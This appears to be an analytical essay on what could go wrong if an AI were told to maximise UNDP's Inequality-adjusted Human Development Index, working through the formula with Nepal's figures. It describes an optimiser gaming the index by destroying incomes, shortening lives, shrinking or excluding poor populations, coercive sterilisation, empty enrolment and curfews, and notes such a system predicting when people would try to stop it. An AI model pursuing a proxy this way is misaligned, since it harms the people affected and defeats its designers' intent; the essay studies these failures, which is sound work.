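# Giving an AI a Measured Index as Its Goal: How the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index Could Be Gamed or Reinterpreted

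## What the index measures, and what it means to make it an AI's goal

The Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index (IHDI) is a number between 0 and 1 that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes for every country with enough data. It combines how long people live, how much schooling they get and how much income they have, and it is lower when any of these is spread unequally. In 2023 it was 0.923 for Iceland and 0.437 for Nepal, according to UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex I HDI Table* (2025).

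The IHDI is a version of the Human Development Index (HDI), which UNDP launched in 1990 in its first Human Development Report. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq led that report, and the Indian economist Amartya Sen helped him design the index. Sen had argued that development means growth in what people are able to do and to be, which he called their capabilities, and that income is only one means to it. He doubted at first that a single number could capture that idea. Ul Haq replied that politicians and newspapers would keep looking at gross national product until somebody gave them another single number, so the HDI began as a way to compete for their attention. The HDI uses national averages, which can be high even when half the population has very little, so UNDP added the IHDI in 2010 to account for inequality.

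Indices like this attract designers of AI systems because a system that optimises needs a target it can compute. Nobody knows how to compute whether people's lives are going well, but a computer can calculate an index of health, education and income. What would happen if someone told a capable AI to raise that index?

The IHDI is a good test case for this report because its formula is short and public, economists have argued over it for decades, and its inequality adjustment already blocks some simple ways to game it, such as raising the average by making rich people richer. If it fails as a goal, the reason will not be that it was carelessly designed.

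### Proxies and pressure

An *objective* is the quantity that designers build, train or tell a system to maximise. The *true goal* is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity they use in place of the true goal. *Optimisation pressure* is how widely and hard the system searches for actions that raise its objective.

Suppose a man wants to get fitter and buys a wristband that counts his steps. Fitness is his true goal and the step count is his proxy. When he tries to make the count as high as possible, it also becomes his objective. In the first week he doesn't push hard to raise it, and it works well as a proxy because the obvious way to add steps is to walk. Then his insurer offers him a discount for a high count. He gives up swimming because it adds no steps, and he starts raising the count without exercising, first by shaking his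 wrist while he watches television and then by clipping the band to his dog.

The wristband works as it did in the first week, and walking is still just as good for him. But he has considered more ways of adding steps, and most of the new ones do nothing for his heart. A proxy can work very well for the few actions a person would ordinarily consider and poorly for a larger set, so a number that is a sensible target for a weak optimiser can be a bad one for a strong optimiser.

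### Goodhart's law

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". He was referring to the relation between the money supply and the rest of the economy, which looked stable until policymakers tried to base policy on it. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

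Strathern's claim is stronger than Goodhart's, though people quote them as if they were the same. Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships, while Strathern's sentence covers any measure and omits the qualifier "tend to". Someone who accepts only Goodhart's claim can still think that a well-made index would remain a good measure under moderate pressure, but someone who accepts Strathern's has no reason to improve the index.

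Neither sentence gives a mechanism. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separated four:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest also chooses measurement error, so the districts with the largest recorded gains in schooling will include many where the survey happened to err upwards.
- Extremal: a relationship that holds over the usual range can fail outside it, so the fact that longer schooling goes with more knowledge in today's countries tells us little about a country that keeps everybody enrolled until 40.
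- Causal: the proxy may go along with the goal without producing it, as when good schools draw more pupils but packing a bad school with pupils leaves it bad.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims learns which number counts and works on that, as when a ministry whose budget depends on the index enrols children who never attend.

Only the adversarial variant needs a second party with its own aims, so the other three could arise even when a system faithfully pursues the number its designers gave it.

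### How UNDP computes the IHDI

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the whole calculation, which starts from four indicators and is simple enough to do by hand.

Life expectancy at birth is how long a newborn would live on average if today's death rates stayed as they are. Expected years of schooling is how many years of education a child starting school would receive if current enrolment rates stayed as they are. Mean years of schooling is the average number of years that adults aged 25 and over have already completed. The income indicator is gross national income (GNI) per person, in 2021 dollars at purchasing power parity, which corrects for differences in prices between countries.

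These come in different units, so UNDP fixes a minimum and a maximum for each, the *goalposts*, and converts every indicator to a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{actual value} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

For income, it first takes the natural logarithm of all three quantities. The table gives the 2025 goalposts and UNDP's worked example, Nepal in 2023.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Nepal | Nepal's score |
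|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | 70.4 | 0.775 |
| Expected years of schooling | 0 | 18 | 13.8 | 0.767 |
| Mean years of schooling | 0 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.300 |
| GNI per person (2021 dollars, logged) | 100 | 75,000 | 4,726 | 0.582 |

UNDP gives a reason for each goalpost. The minimum life expectancy is 20 because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. The maximum of 85 is meant as a realistic aspiration, though Hong Kong, Monaco and San Marino have passed it. Eighteen years of schooling is enough for a master's degree in most countries, and 15 was the highest national average that UNDP projected for 2025. The income floor of 100 dollars allows for subsistence farming and other production that official statistics leave out. The ceiling of 75,000 dollars is meant to stop income above it from adding to the index, and nine countries, including Norway,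 Qatar and Singapore, were over it in 2023.

The logarithm reflects the idea that an extra dollar does less for a person's capabilities the more money the person already has. Each doubling of income per person adds 0.105 to a country's income score, whether from 1,000 dollars to 2,000 or from 20,000 to 40,000.

The education index is the simple average of the two schooling scores, which for Nepal is 0.534. Averaging lets a gain in one score fully offset a shortfall in the other. UNDP defends this by arguing that many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get their children into school.

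To combine health, education and income, UNDP uses the geometric mean, that is, it multiplies the three indices and takes the cube root. This is harsher on lopsided countries than ordinary averaging. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have an ordinary average of 0.7 and a geometric mean of 0.62. For Nepal:

$$\text{HDI} = (0.775 \times 0.534 \times 0.582)^{1/3} = 0.622$$

So far everything rests on averages. The inequality adjustment follows a method that the economists James Foster, Luis Felipe López-Calva and Miguel Székely proposed in 2005, and at its centre is a measure of inequality from Anthony Atkinson's work of 1970. The Atkinson measure has a parameter for how much extra weight the worst-off should get. UNDP sets it at 1, and the formula becomes

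$$A = 1 - \frac{g}{\mu}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the distribution and $\mu$ the ordinary, arithmetic mean. Take two households with incomes of 2,000 and 8,000 dollars. Their arithmetic mean is 5,000, their geometric mean is 4,000, and so $A$ is 0.2. If both had 5,000 the two means would coincide and $A$ would be zero. At this setting a one per cent raise has the same effect on $g$ whoever gets it, which means that 20 dollars for the poorer household does as much as 80 for the richer one.

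A geometric mean is zero if any value in the data is zero. Many adults have no schooling, so UNDP adds one year to everyone's total before it measures inequality in education.

Each of the three indices then shrinks by its own $A$. Nepal's figures are 0.150 for life expectancy, 0.398 for education and 0.319 for income:

- health: (1 − 0.150) × 0.775 = 0.659
- education: (1 − 0.398) × 0.534 = 0.320
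- income: (1 − 0.319) × 0.582 = 0.397

The geometric mean of these is the IHDI:

$$\text{IHDI} = (0.659 \times 0.320 \times 0.397)^{1/3} = 0.437$$

Adjusting for inequality lowers Nepal's HDI by 29.7 per cent. In UNDP's table, it lowers Iceland's by 5.0 per cent, from 0.972 to 0.923.

### Where the numbers come from

UNDP collects almost none of this data itself. According to the technical notes, the life expectancy data come from the UN's population division; the schooling data from UNESCO, Eurostat and two large programmes of household surveys; and the income data from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Statistics Division. The purchasing power figures are based on a price-collecting exercise whose latest round, in 2021, covered 176 economies.

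The inequality terms use other data and do not all measure the same kind of inequality. The schooling and income terms use surveys of living people. The life expectancy term uses life tables, which show how many members of an imaginary cohort would die at each age. By this measure, lifespans are very unequal in a country where many infants die and the survivors reach 75, even if rich and poor families lose children at the same rate.

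All of these sources issue corrections, and Outlook India's *India Crosses High Human Development Threshold* (2026) reports that UNDP recalculates past HDI values with each edition. India's HDI for 2023 was 0.685 in the 2025 report and 0.692 in the 2026 report. The 0.007 increase came from the recalculation, not from anything India did. In the revised series, India's HDI rose from 0.699 in 2024 to 0.700 in 2025, which moved the country from "medium" to "high" human development.

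The 2026 report came out on 1 December 2026, and its figures for India fit the 2025 rules. The formula above gives 0.699 for a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 mean years of schooling, and income of 10,332 dollars a head. The published value is 0.700, and rounding can account for the difference. Mukherjee (2026), in *India breaks into high human development league for the first time*, puts inequality at 15.1 per cent for life expectancy, 36.9 per cent for education and 36.1 per cent for income. Adjusting for these lowers 0.700 to 0.490, which matches the IHDI that UNDP published. One country's figures cannot prove that no goalpost moved, but they are evidence against the most likely change, a higher ceiling on mean schooling now that 2025 has passed. Raising that ceiling by even one year would have put India at 0.693.

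UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) found that the global HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. This was the slowest progress since the index began, excluding the pandemic years. At the current pace, the world will reach the "very high" category, which starts at 0.800, around 2060 instead of around 2030, as it would have on the earlier trend. The projected shortfall is about two and a half times larger in the least developed countries than in the mostly rich OECD countries. Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low; 2030 target slips to 2060* (2026) points out that the world economy kept growing at its usual rate of about 2.3 per cent a year. Inequality lowers the HDI by a global average of 21.5 per cent, according to Mukherjee.

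### What UNDP says the index misses

According to the technical notes, the IHDI's main weakness is that it does not register when deprivations fall on the same person. For example, two towns might each have a hundred adults, of whom fifty finished school and fifty never went, and fifty earn a decent living and fifty earn next to nothing. In the first town, the fifty who never went to school are also the fifty who earn next to nothing. In the second, the fifty who never went to school earn a decent living. Both towns have the same averages and distributions, so their education and income terms are identical, even though half the adults in the first town lack both schooling and a decent income and nobody in the second lacks both.

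UNDP explains that it cannot fix this with the data it has. Measuring overlaps would require a single survey that records each person's health, schooling and income, and many countries have no such survey.

The index also omits many things it was never meant to cover, including friendship, physical safety, political freedom and what pupils learn at school. It omits the natural world too, which UNDP began to score separately in 2026. Countries at the bottom and the top of the HDI do about equally well on that score (0.62 and 0.61). These omissions don't reflect badly on UNDP, because its notes describe each part of the index as a "proxy" for capabilities, and a proxy for three things people care about is useful when the alternative is gross national product.

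### From yardstick to objective

UNDP uses the IHDI to describe countries after the fact. Making it an AI's objective requires further decisions. The designers must decide whose IHDI the system should raise, since the world figure and national figures can move in different directions, and some countries lack the data to have an IHDI at all. They must also choose a date for measuring the result, because a primary school reform doesn't raise mean years of schooling until the pupils turn 25. Finally, they must choose between the number UNDP publishes and the conditions it is supposed to reflect. India's revision shows that the two can differ without anyone cheating, and by more than the world's progress in a year.

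With those points settled, the formula becomes a list of prices. Start from Nepal in 2023 and change one thing at a time:

- One more year of life expectancy adds about 0.003 to the IHDI.
- Ten per cent more income for everyone adds about 0.004.
- One more year of mean schooling, with inequality as it was, adds about 0.009.
- Halving inequality in schooling, with the average as it was, adds about 0.044.

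A system comparing these would pay close attention to adults with no schooling. UNDP adds one year to everybody's total, so an adult's first year of school raises the geometric mean as much as eight more years do for an adult who already has seven. This weighting is defensible as a description of what matters, since learning to read probably changes a life more than a second degree does. But it also gives an optimiser an incentive to find the easiest thing that a survey will record as one year of school.

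UNDP also notes that if the distribution improves within one group and doesn't change for everyone else, the measure for the whole society improves too. This would suit a system working at scale, because it could divide the work by district and tell from local results whether the national figure is moving in the right direction. The property would be just as useful to a planner with honest methods.

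The formula does not distinguish good ways of raising the score from bad ones. An AI could raise it by teaching people to read. It could also make real changes that the statistics record correctly but that leave nobody better off (*gaming*), adopt an odd interpretation of "schooling" or "income" (*reinterpretation*), or alter the surveys and databases themselves (*measurement tampering*). Governments have all these options today, but they mostly raise their HDI through clinics, schools and jobs, which they want for other reasons. A capable AI with the IHDI as its only objective would not have those other reasons, and it could search far more widely than a ministry can for ways to raise the score.

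People who take that worry seriously disagree about the remedy. Some think any fixed index will stop tracking how good people's lives are once a strong enough optimiser pursues it, however well its designers chose the components. Others blame the IHDI in particular and would add what it leaves out until improving lives is the easiest way to raise the score. A third proposal accepts an imperfect index but limits how the system searches for ways to raise it, for example by having it stop at a good-enough score or stay close to things people already do. The most radical proposal is to have the system treat the index as evidence of what people want, rather than as its objective, and weigh it against whatever else it learns about them.

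## The case that a fixed index will be gamed

Most people who expect a fixed index like the IHDI to fail argue that any formula short enough to write down leaves out something people care about, and that a strong optimiser will eventually sacrifice whatever is left out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the fragility of value. He thinks human value has many parts and that losing one can make the rest worthless. The philosopher Carlsmith discusses Yudkowsky's examples in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. If a goal leaves out boredom, the best possible future might be one excellent experience repeated forever. If it leaves out contact with reality, people could spend their lives in machines that feed them pleasant illusions. If it leaves out consciousness, the future need not contain anyone conscious. Each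 of these goals nearly describes what people want, but Yudkowsky thinks maximising any of them would produce almost nothing of value.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes "perverse instantiation", in which a system meets the stated criterion of its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In his example, designers tell a system to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, blames such failures on giving machines fixed objectives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares the designers to King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food.

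The closest thing Carlsmith has found to a formal argument that a fixed index will be gamed is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Once a strong optimiser has gone far beyond the actions people ordinarily consider, the highest possible proxy score is no evidence of how good an outcome is. We should therefore expect that outcome to be about as good as one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter has no people in it. Yudkowsky adds that greater intelligence won't fix this, because a system with a wrong belief about how to raise the index will learn from its failed predictions, but it gets no such correction from the world if its goal is wrong.

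Carlsmith does not think the argument is conclusive, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the proxy and the goal diverge. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special cases of "slightly different", since removing consciousness from a list of what matters is a large change. Carlsmith himself worries that the argument proves too much. No two people have exactly the same values, so at full strength it implies that a future shaped by any other person's values would be worthless to us. He expects that many people would create far better futures than that. If he is right, some gaps between proxy and goal are survivable, and we cannot tell from the argument alone whether the IHDI's gaps are among them.

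We can check that directly because the formula is a few lines long. The examples below apply UNDP's 2025 rules to small invented populations and to Nepal's 2023 figures. Except where a named author supplies a number, we calculated the results ourselves rather than taking them from UNDP or any published study.

### Income that lowers the score

The income score uses the logarithm of average income, but UNDP computes the inequality factor that multiplies it from incomes "in levels", meaning without logarithms, so that the index registers the full effect of income inequality. With $m$ for mean income and $g$ for the geometric mean, the income component is

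$$C = \frac{g}{m} \times \frac{\ln(m/100)}{\ln(75{,}000/100)}$$

In a hypothetical country, half the people have 1,000 dollars a year and the other half have 16,000. Something then destroys part of the richer half's income, and the poorer half gets none of it.

| Richer half's income | Mean income | Inequality factor | Logged score | Income component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8,500 | 0.471 | 0.671 | 0.316 |
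| 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.866 | 0.453 | 0.392 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

Destroying more than four fifths of the richer half's income raises the income component from 0.316 to 0.392. If health and education stay the same, the country's IHDI rises by about 7 per cent while its ordinary HDI falls by about 12 per cent. An income of 3,000 dollars for the richer half very nearly maximises the score. Even if the destruction continues until everybody has 1,000 dollars, the score is still higher than at the start.

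To find out whose income does this, write $L$ for $\ln(m/100)$ and take the logarithm of the formula:

$$\ln C = \ln g - \ln m + \ln L - \text{constant}$$

Now give one person out of $n$, whose income is $x$, a small raise. For each extra dollar, the first term goes up by $1/(nx)$, the second takes away $1/(nm)$ and the third adds $1/(nmL)$. The total is positive only if

$$\frac{1}{x} > \frac{1}{m} - \frac{1}{mL}, \quad\text{which means}\quad x < m \times \frac{L}{L-1}$$

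This holds for any country with a mean income above 272 dollars, where $L$ is greater than 1. For Nepal, $m$ is 4,726 and $L$ is 3.856, so the threshold is about 6,400 dollars. Raising the pay of anyone who earns more than that lowers Nepal's IHDI, and cutting their pay raises it.

Concern for the poor doesn't justify the negative value this formula gives to a rich person's extra dollar. Even someone who gives the poor strong priority would say that dollar has a very small positive value.

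The fault comes from combining two designs. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster worked out the method UNDP adopted. In *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (HDI)* (2010), they left income unlogged and started the scale at zero. Their income component is the geometric mean divided by a fixed ceiling, so a raise for anyone improves it. They explain in a footnote that UNDP then took the ratio of their index with inequality to their index without it, and applied that ratio to an HDI that uses logged income. They do not mention what this does to high earners. The economist Sudhir Anand came close to the problem in *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018), a long critique of UNDP's indices. He asks in a footnote whether individual incomes should be logged too, but sets the question aside because it doesn't affect the point he is making there. An optimiser could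 find the fault by trying a few numbers, without knowing any theory of inequality.

Redistribution would score much better than destruction. If all the money taken from the richer half reached the poorer half, everyone would have 8,500 dollars and the component would be 0.671. A system able to collect and transfer the money honestly would therefore prefer redistribution. But it would have little reason to care if money were lost along the way, because the score would rise even if all of it were lost.

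The derivation assumes that the national accounts and the household survey move together. UNDP uses the accounts for average income and the survey for inequality, so there is a second way to cheat when they diverge. National income includes profits that companies keep, while the survey covers only what households receive or spend. Suppose Nepal's national income doubled, but the whole increase stayed inside locally owned mines that employed nobody, leaving households with no extra money to spend. The income score would rise from 0.582 to 0.687 and the inequality factor would stay at 0.681, so the IHDI would rise from 0.437 to 0.462.

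UNDP's 2010 rules, which Anand quotes, could have rewarded taking away the poorest people's entire income. To keep the geometric mean above zero, UNDP replaced zero incomes with the lowest positive income. Suppose the poorest one per cent have 10 dollars a year each and the next-lowest income is 500. If they lost their 10 dollars, UNDP would have counted their incomes as 500, and the income component would have risen by about 4 per cent. According to Anand, Amartya Sen called the jump at zero a "horrendous discontinuity".

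### The same test on schooling and health

The education component has a similar fault. The inequality measure covers only adults' completed years, which make up just half of the education index, so an extra year for an adult who already has plenty takes away more through measured inequality than it adds through the average. With Nepal's figures, an extra year for someone who has already completed $s$ years raises the score only if

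$$\frac{1}{s+1} + \frac{1}{30 \times 0.533} > \frac{1}{5.5}$$

Here 0.533 is Nepal's education index, one year of mean schooling adds a thirtieth to that index, and 5.5 is the average of 4.5 years of schooling plus the one year that UNDP adds for everyone. The condition holds for people with up to about 7.4 years of schooling. A woman with ten years of school who took evening classes for two more would lower Nepal's IHDI very slightly, so a system trying to raise the IHDI would have a reason to close those classes.

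Health is different. Anand objects that inequality in life expectancy makes no sense, because life expectancy at birth belongs to a group and no individual has one. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, in a paper for UNDP, has a simple answer. The individual counterpart, as Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, points out, is how long each person lives, and mortality tables give the distribution. With $\mu$ for the average lifespan and $g$ now for the geometric mean of lifespans, the health component is

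$$\frac{g}{\mu} \times \frac{\mu - 20}{65} = \frac{g}{65}\left(1 - \frac{20}{\mu}\right)$$

When anyone lives longer, both $g$ and the bracket rise, so the component rises too. Health differs from income here because a one per cent rise in average lifespan raises the health score by more than one per cent, which more than offsets the division by $\mu$. A one per cent rise in average income raises the logged score by much less than one per cent.

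That protection ends at a life expectancy of 85, which Hong Kong has already passed. This assumes that UNDP caps the score at 1, as a scale from 0 to 1 implies. Above 85, the health component is just $g/\mu$, and anyone who outlives the average lowers it. Suppose half of a population lives to 80 and half to 100. The component is 0.994. Shortening the longer lives by ten years would cut life expectancy from 90 to 85 but raise the component slightly, to 0.998.

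This is probably the most useful example for Yudkowsky's side. In Nepal, longer lives always raise the health score, and nobody looking at data from ordinary countries would notice anything wrong. The relationship reverses only at the top of the scale, where a successful optimiser would end up.

### Losing the poor

In the earlier example, half the country's people have incomes of 1,000 dollars and half have 16,000. If the poorer half were no longer there, the income component would rise from 0.316 to 0.767, even though everyone who remained would still have an income of 16,000 dollars.

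Economists know this problem from poverty statistics. In *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement* (2007), Ravi Kanbur and Diganta Mukherjee pointed out that the usual measures of poverty fall when a poor person dies because of poverty. They proposed measures that account for the rich living longer.

The IHDI has some protection that a poverty rate lacks, because it also counts lifespans. If half the people of every age died in one year, life expectancy for that year would be under two years and the health component would be zero. But the next year's figure would use only that year's deaths. If the designers judged a system on the IHDI ten years later, the massacre would not count against it.

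Slower killing carries a larger penalty because the deaths keep lowering measured life expectancy, but the penalty is smaller than one might hope. If the poor fall from half of the population to a quarter, mean income becomes 12,250 dollars, the geometric mean 8,000, and the income component 0.474. Life expectancy would have to fall from 70 years to about 53 to cancel that gain, or by somewhat less once we allow for lifespans becoming more unequal.

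Preventing births among the poor doesn't change death rates, so the health component stays the same. Over a generation or two, the poor can shrink from half the population to a quarter without a single early death. That would raise the income component by as much as increasing every poor person's income from 1,000 dollars to about 2,600. Some policies with this effect are good. Many women in poor districts want contraception and can't get it, and supplying it would improve their lives. But forced sterilisation would produce the same score if it prevented the same number of births.

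A national target also gives an AI a reason to keep poor people out. Suppose a country where everyone earns 16,000 dollars admits enough migrants to make up a tenth of its population, and the migrants' incomes rise from 1,000 dollars to 4,000. Nobody already in the country loses anything, but the income component of its index falls from 0.767 to 0.710.

### Enrolment without learning

Nobody has to die or lose money in the case most likely to tempt an ordinary ministry. Suppose a system got every young person in Nepal onto a register and into a room until expected schooling rose from 13.8 years to the goalpost of 18, and nobody taught them anything after the age at which they would otherwise have left. The education index would become

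$$\frac{1.000 + 0.300}{2} = 0.650$$

After the deduction for inequality this is 0.391, and the IHDI is

$$(0.659 \times 0.391 \times 0.397)^{1/3} = 0.468$$

That is a rise of 0.031 from the actual 0.437. To get the same rise another way, Nepal would have to either add about eleven years to life expectancy or more than double everyone's income.

The deduction for inequality does not help here because it leaves out children. In the short run, it would stay the same even if all the additional school places went to children from rich families. When the pupils turned 25, the years they had spent enrolled without learning would begin to count a second time, as completed schooling.

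Alkire and Foster acknowledge that years of schooling are a weak proxy for knowledge, because they don't reflect the quality of schools, what pupils learn outside them, or differences between pupils at the same school. They also note that someone who takes six years to finish a doctorate scores higher than someone who finishes an equivalent one in four. An optimiser could exploit this by making every course longer.

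School attendance without learning is a much more ordinary failure than destroying incomes, so it is better evidence about what a moderately capable system would do. It adds as much to the score as good teaching and is cheaper, so a system with a budget would choose it without having to search for unusual strategies.

### What a year of life is worth

The cases so far depend on faults that a careful designer might hope to remove. The trade-offs built into the formula are harder to get rid of, because every composite index has to set how much gain in one part offsets a loss in another.

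With inequality unchanged, one more year of life expectancy raises the logarithm of the IHDI by a third of $1/(\text{life expectancy} - 20)$. One more dollar of income a head raises it by a third of $1/(mL)$. Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year of life expectancy in annual income per person:

$$\text{value of a year} = \frac{m L}{\text{life expectancy} - 20}$$

In Nepal, one year of life expectancy counts as much in the IHDI as about 360 dollars of annual income per person (4,726 × 3.856 / 50.4). In a country at the income ceiling with a life expectancy of 80, it counts as much as about 8,300 dollars (75,000 × 6.620 / 60). A system trying to raise Nepal's IHDI would accept an industry that raised everyone's income by a tenth but polluted the air enough to cut life expectancy by a year. It would also give up nearly three years of life expectancy for one more year of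 average adult schooling.

Martin Ravallion, who directed the World Bank's research on development, objected to these rates when UNDP revised the HDI in 2010. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, calculated more extreme values under that year's formula, with an extra year of life expectancy worth 0.51 dollars in Zimbabwe and 8,800 dollars in Qatar. Anand traces the Zimbabwean figure to the country's recorded income of 176 dollars a head, when the formula's minimum was 163. This gave Zimbabwe an income score of about 0.01, and because the HDI multiplies its scores, gains in the others added almost nothing. Ravallion calculated that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. With the present minimum of 100 dollars, the extra year in Zimbabwe would have been worth a little under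 four dollars.

His fuller critique concerned what readers of the index fail to notice. *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012) argues that the 2010 revision greatly reduced the weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. The working paper behind that article warns that a poor country's HDI could still improve even if its health care collapsed and its life expectancy fell. This warning applies well to an optimising system.

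Francisco Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the reports, replied that Ravallion had misread the numbers. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, he argued that the HDI is an index of capabilities, not a utility function or a measure of social welfare. Income greatly expands people's capabilities when they lack food and shelter but adds almost nothing when they are rich, so in Qatar it takes an enormous sum to match what a year of life contributes. He also defended the geometric mean. The old formula added the three scores, so a country in the middle of an HIV epidemic had no more reason to work on health than before, which he thought was plainly wrong.

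Ravallion was unpersuaded. He asked why Rodríguez had objected to the old formula if trade-offs don't matter, since the whole complaint against it was about trade-offs. He added that the weight on longevity had itself fallen in poor countries, so the treatment of income couldn't be the full explanation. He preferred a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty, though *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* later found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but less sensible rankings.

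Anand sided with Ravallion on the moral question, arguing that an extra year of life should count equally wherever it occurs and that an index that values it less in poorer and less educated countries goes against the idea of human development. Fleurbaey disagrees, arguing that anyone offered an extra year would rather spend it with the income and education of Italy than with those of Zimbabwe, so the year adds more to how well an Italian life goes. He thinks saving lives in Zimbabwe should still come first because people there are worse off, but that priority requires a further judgement about whom to help, which UNDP's country scores don't include.

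Fleurbaey seems right about what an index of living conditions should look like, but his defence depends on nobody maximising the index. He writes that maximising the unweighted sum of the countries' HDIs would be "a very unappealing objective". For example, one more year of life expectancy adds about 0.0041 to Nepal's HDI, but about 0.0054 to that of a country with maximum education and income scores and a life expectancy of 80. If the extra year cost the same in both countries, a system told to maximise the sum would send its doctors to the rich one.

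Rodríguez's defence has the same limit. He may well be correct that the HDI was never a welfare function, but designers who make it an AI's objective are using it as one. The tradeoffs Ravallion found in the formula then determine how much of one thing the system will give up for another.

### What the index leaves out

An AI that maximizes the index gives no weight to anything the formula omits. Russell has long warned that if an objective depends on only some of the things people care about, a system will often push the others to extremes whenever doing so raises the objective even slightly.

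In Nepal, the IHDI treats an extra year of life expectancy as worth 360 dollars of annual income per person, so a month is worth 30 dollars. If a permanent night-time curfew prevented enough road deaths and murders to add a month to life expectancy, a system maximising the index would impose it as long as it cost the economy less than 30 dollars per person a year. The system would ignore the loss of everybody's evenings. It would also accept censorship or arbitrary arrest if they raised the index overall. Physical safety affects the index only when danger kills people, keeps them out of school or costs them money, so a beating that does none of these things would not lower it.

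Even health is mostly missing from the IHDI. As Alkire and Foster say, its inequality measure for health ignores illness and disability and counts only whether people are physically alive. A drug that kept a few thousand people unconscious and breathing for another year would therefore raise the index, but an operation that restored sight to a million old people would not, unless it also lengthened their lives or raised incomes.

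Under light optimisation pressure, these omissions may do little damage. A ministry that builds clinics to lengthen lives will also cure many non-fatal diseases. The omissions become a problem when a system can search for actions that lengthen lives and do nothing else, or that lengthen lives while damaging something the index omits. Theorems give conditions under which optimising some attributes of a situation drives down the omitted ones, and those conditions matter more than any single example. The arithmetic here shows only that the IHDI can rise while things it omits stay the same or get worse, and that several ways to do this are easy to find.

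### Would a sensible system do any of this?

The obvious objection is that no sensible system would destroy people's wages to raise the index, because any system clever enough to manage a national economy would know that UNDP's economists didn't want that. Governments have had this formula since 2010 and haven't cut middle-class incomes to improve their scores. The best scores also mostly go to decent outcomes. Sharing income equally scores 0.671, compared with 0.392 for destroying it.

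The last of these points is weaker than it looks, because a system with limited means will compare what each action adds to the score with what it costs, and it can choose an action that doesn't produce the best possible score. Empty classrooms cost less than good schools, and reducing births among the poor may cost less than raising their wages. The example of governments doesn't help much either, because a system with the IHDI as its only objective would have no voters to answer to.

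The point about understanding is more serious. A system that had learned from human writing would easily see what UNDP meant by the index, unlike the overly literal machine that Bostrom's smiling faces suggest. But it might not act on that knowledge. If designers build it to pursue only the computed number, knowing UNDP's intentions will help it mainly to predict when somebody will try to stop it. If they instead tell it in words to raise the IHDI, and it takes the instruction as a good civil servant would, it will reject most of these schemes without calculating their effect on the index. How much of the objection holds therefore depends on whether a system instructed in words would read the index's terms as they were meant.

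## The case for building a better index

Someone could accept all of these calculations and conclude only that UNDP should fix its formula. If a system can raise Nepal's IHDI by cutting the pay of better-off workers, the formula has a flaw, and economists know how to correct flaws of this kind. On this view, the designers can revise the index each time they learn of a new way to game it, until improving lives becomes the easiest way to raise the score.

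### Repairing the formula

The income fault comes from combining a logged average with an inequality factor based on unlogged incomes. The simplest repair puts $g$, the geometric mean of incomes, inside the logarithm and drops the separate factor:

$$C = \frac{\ln(g/100)}{\ln(75{,}000/100)}$$

The logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so this amounts to giving each person an income score and averaging the scores. A raise improves one person's score and leaves the others alone, so it cannot lower the average. In the invented country where half the people have 1,000 dollars a year and the other half have 16,000, destroying the richer half's income no longer pays:

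| Richer half's income | UNDP's income component | Repaired component |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.316 | 0.557 |
| 3,000 | 0.392 | 0.431 |
| 1,000 | 0.348 | 0.348 |

The drawback of the repair is that it penalizes inequality much less. In Nepal, inequality lowers the income score from 0.582 to 0.397 under UNDP's rules, but only to 0.524 under the repaired ones, so the IHDI is 0.480 instead of 0.437. A system using the repaired index would gain less by narrowing income gaps.

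Alkire and Foster's original design, which uses unlogged income and scales that start at zero, avoids the fault without reducing the penalty. But it gives much less weight to length of life. Under this design, a year of life expectancy is worth average income divided by life expectancy. For Nepal, that is about 67 dollars of annual income per person, compared with 360 under UNDP's formula and about 325 under the repaired one. A system using Alkire and Foster's formula would therefore accept a much greater loss of life from pollution in exchange for the same growth.

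UNDP could fix the education fault in a similar way, by applying the deduction for inequality only to adults' completed schooling and not to children's expected schooling. More schooling for anyone would then raise the score, including evening classes for the well educated. But the change would also give enrolment a larger share of the education component. Filling Nepal's classrooms with teenagers who are taught nothing would raise that component by 25 per cent, compared with 22 per cent now.

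### Which things to count

An index that counts years of schooling can miss whether teenagers are being taught, and the usual remedy is to measure what pupils learn. The World Bank's Human Capital Index does this by scaling years of schooling by pupils' scores in international tests. An AI system given such an index as its goal would gain nothing from keeping teenagers in school without teaching them, but it would gain from drilling them in whatever the tests contain.

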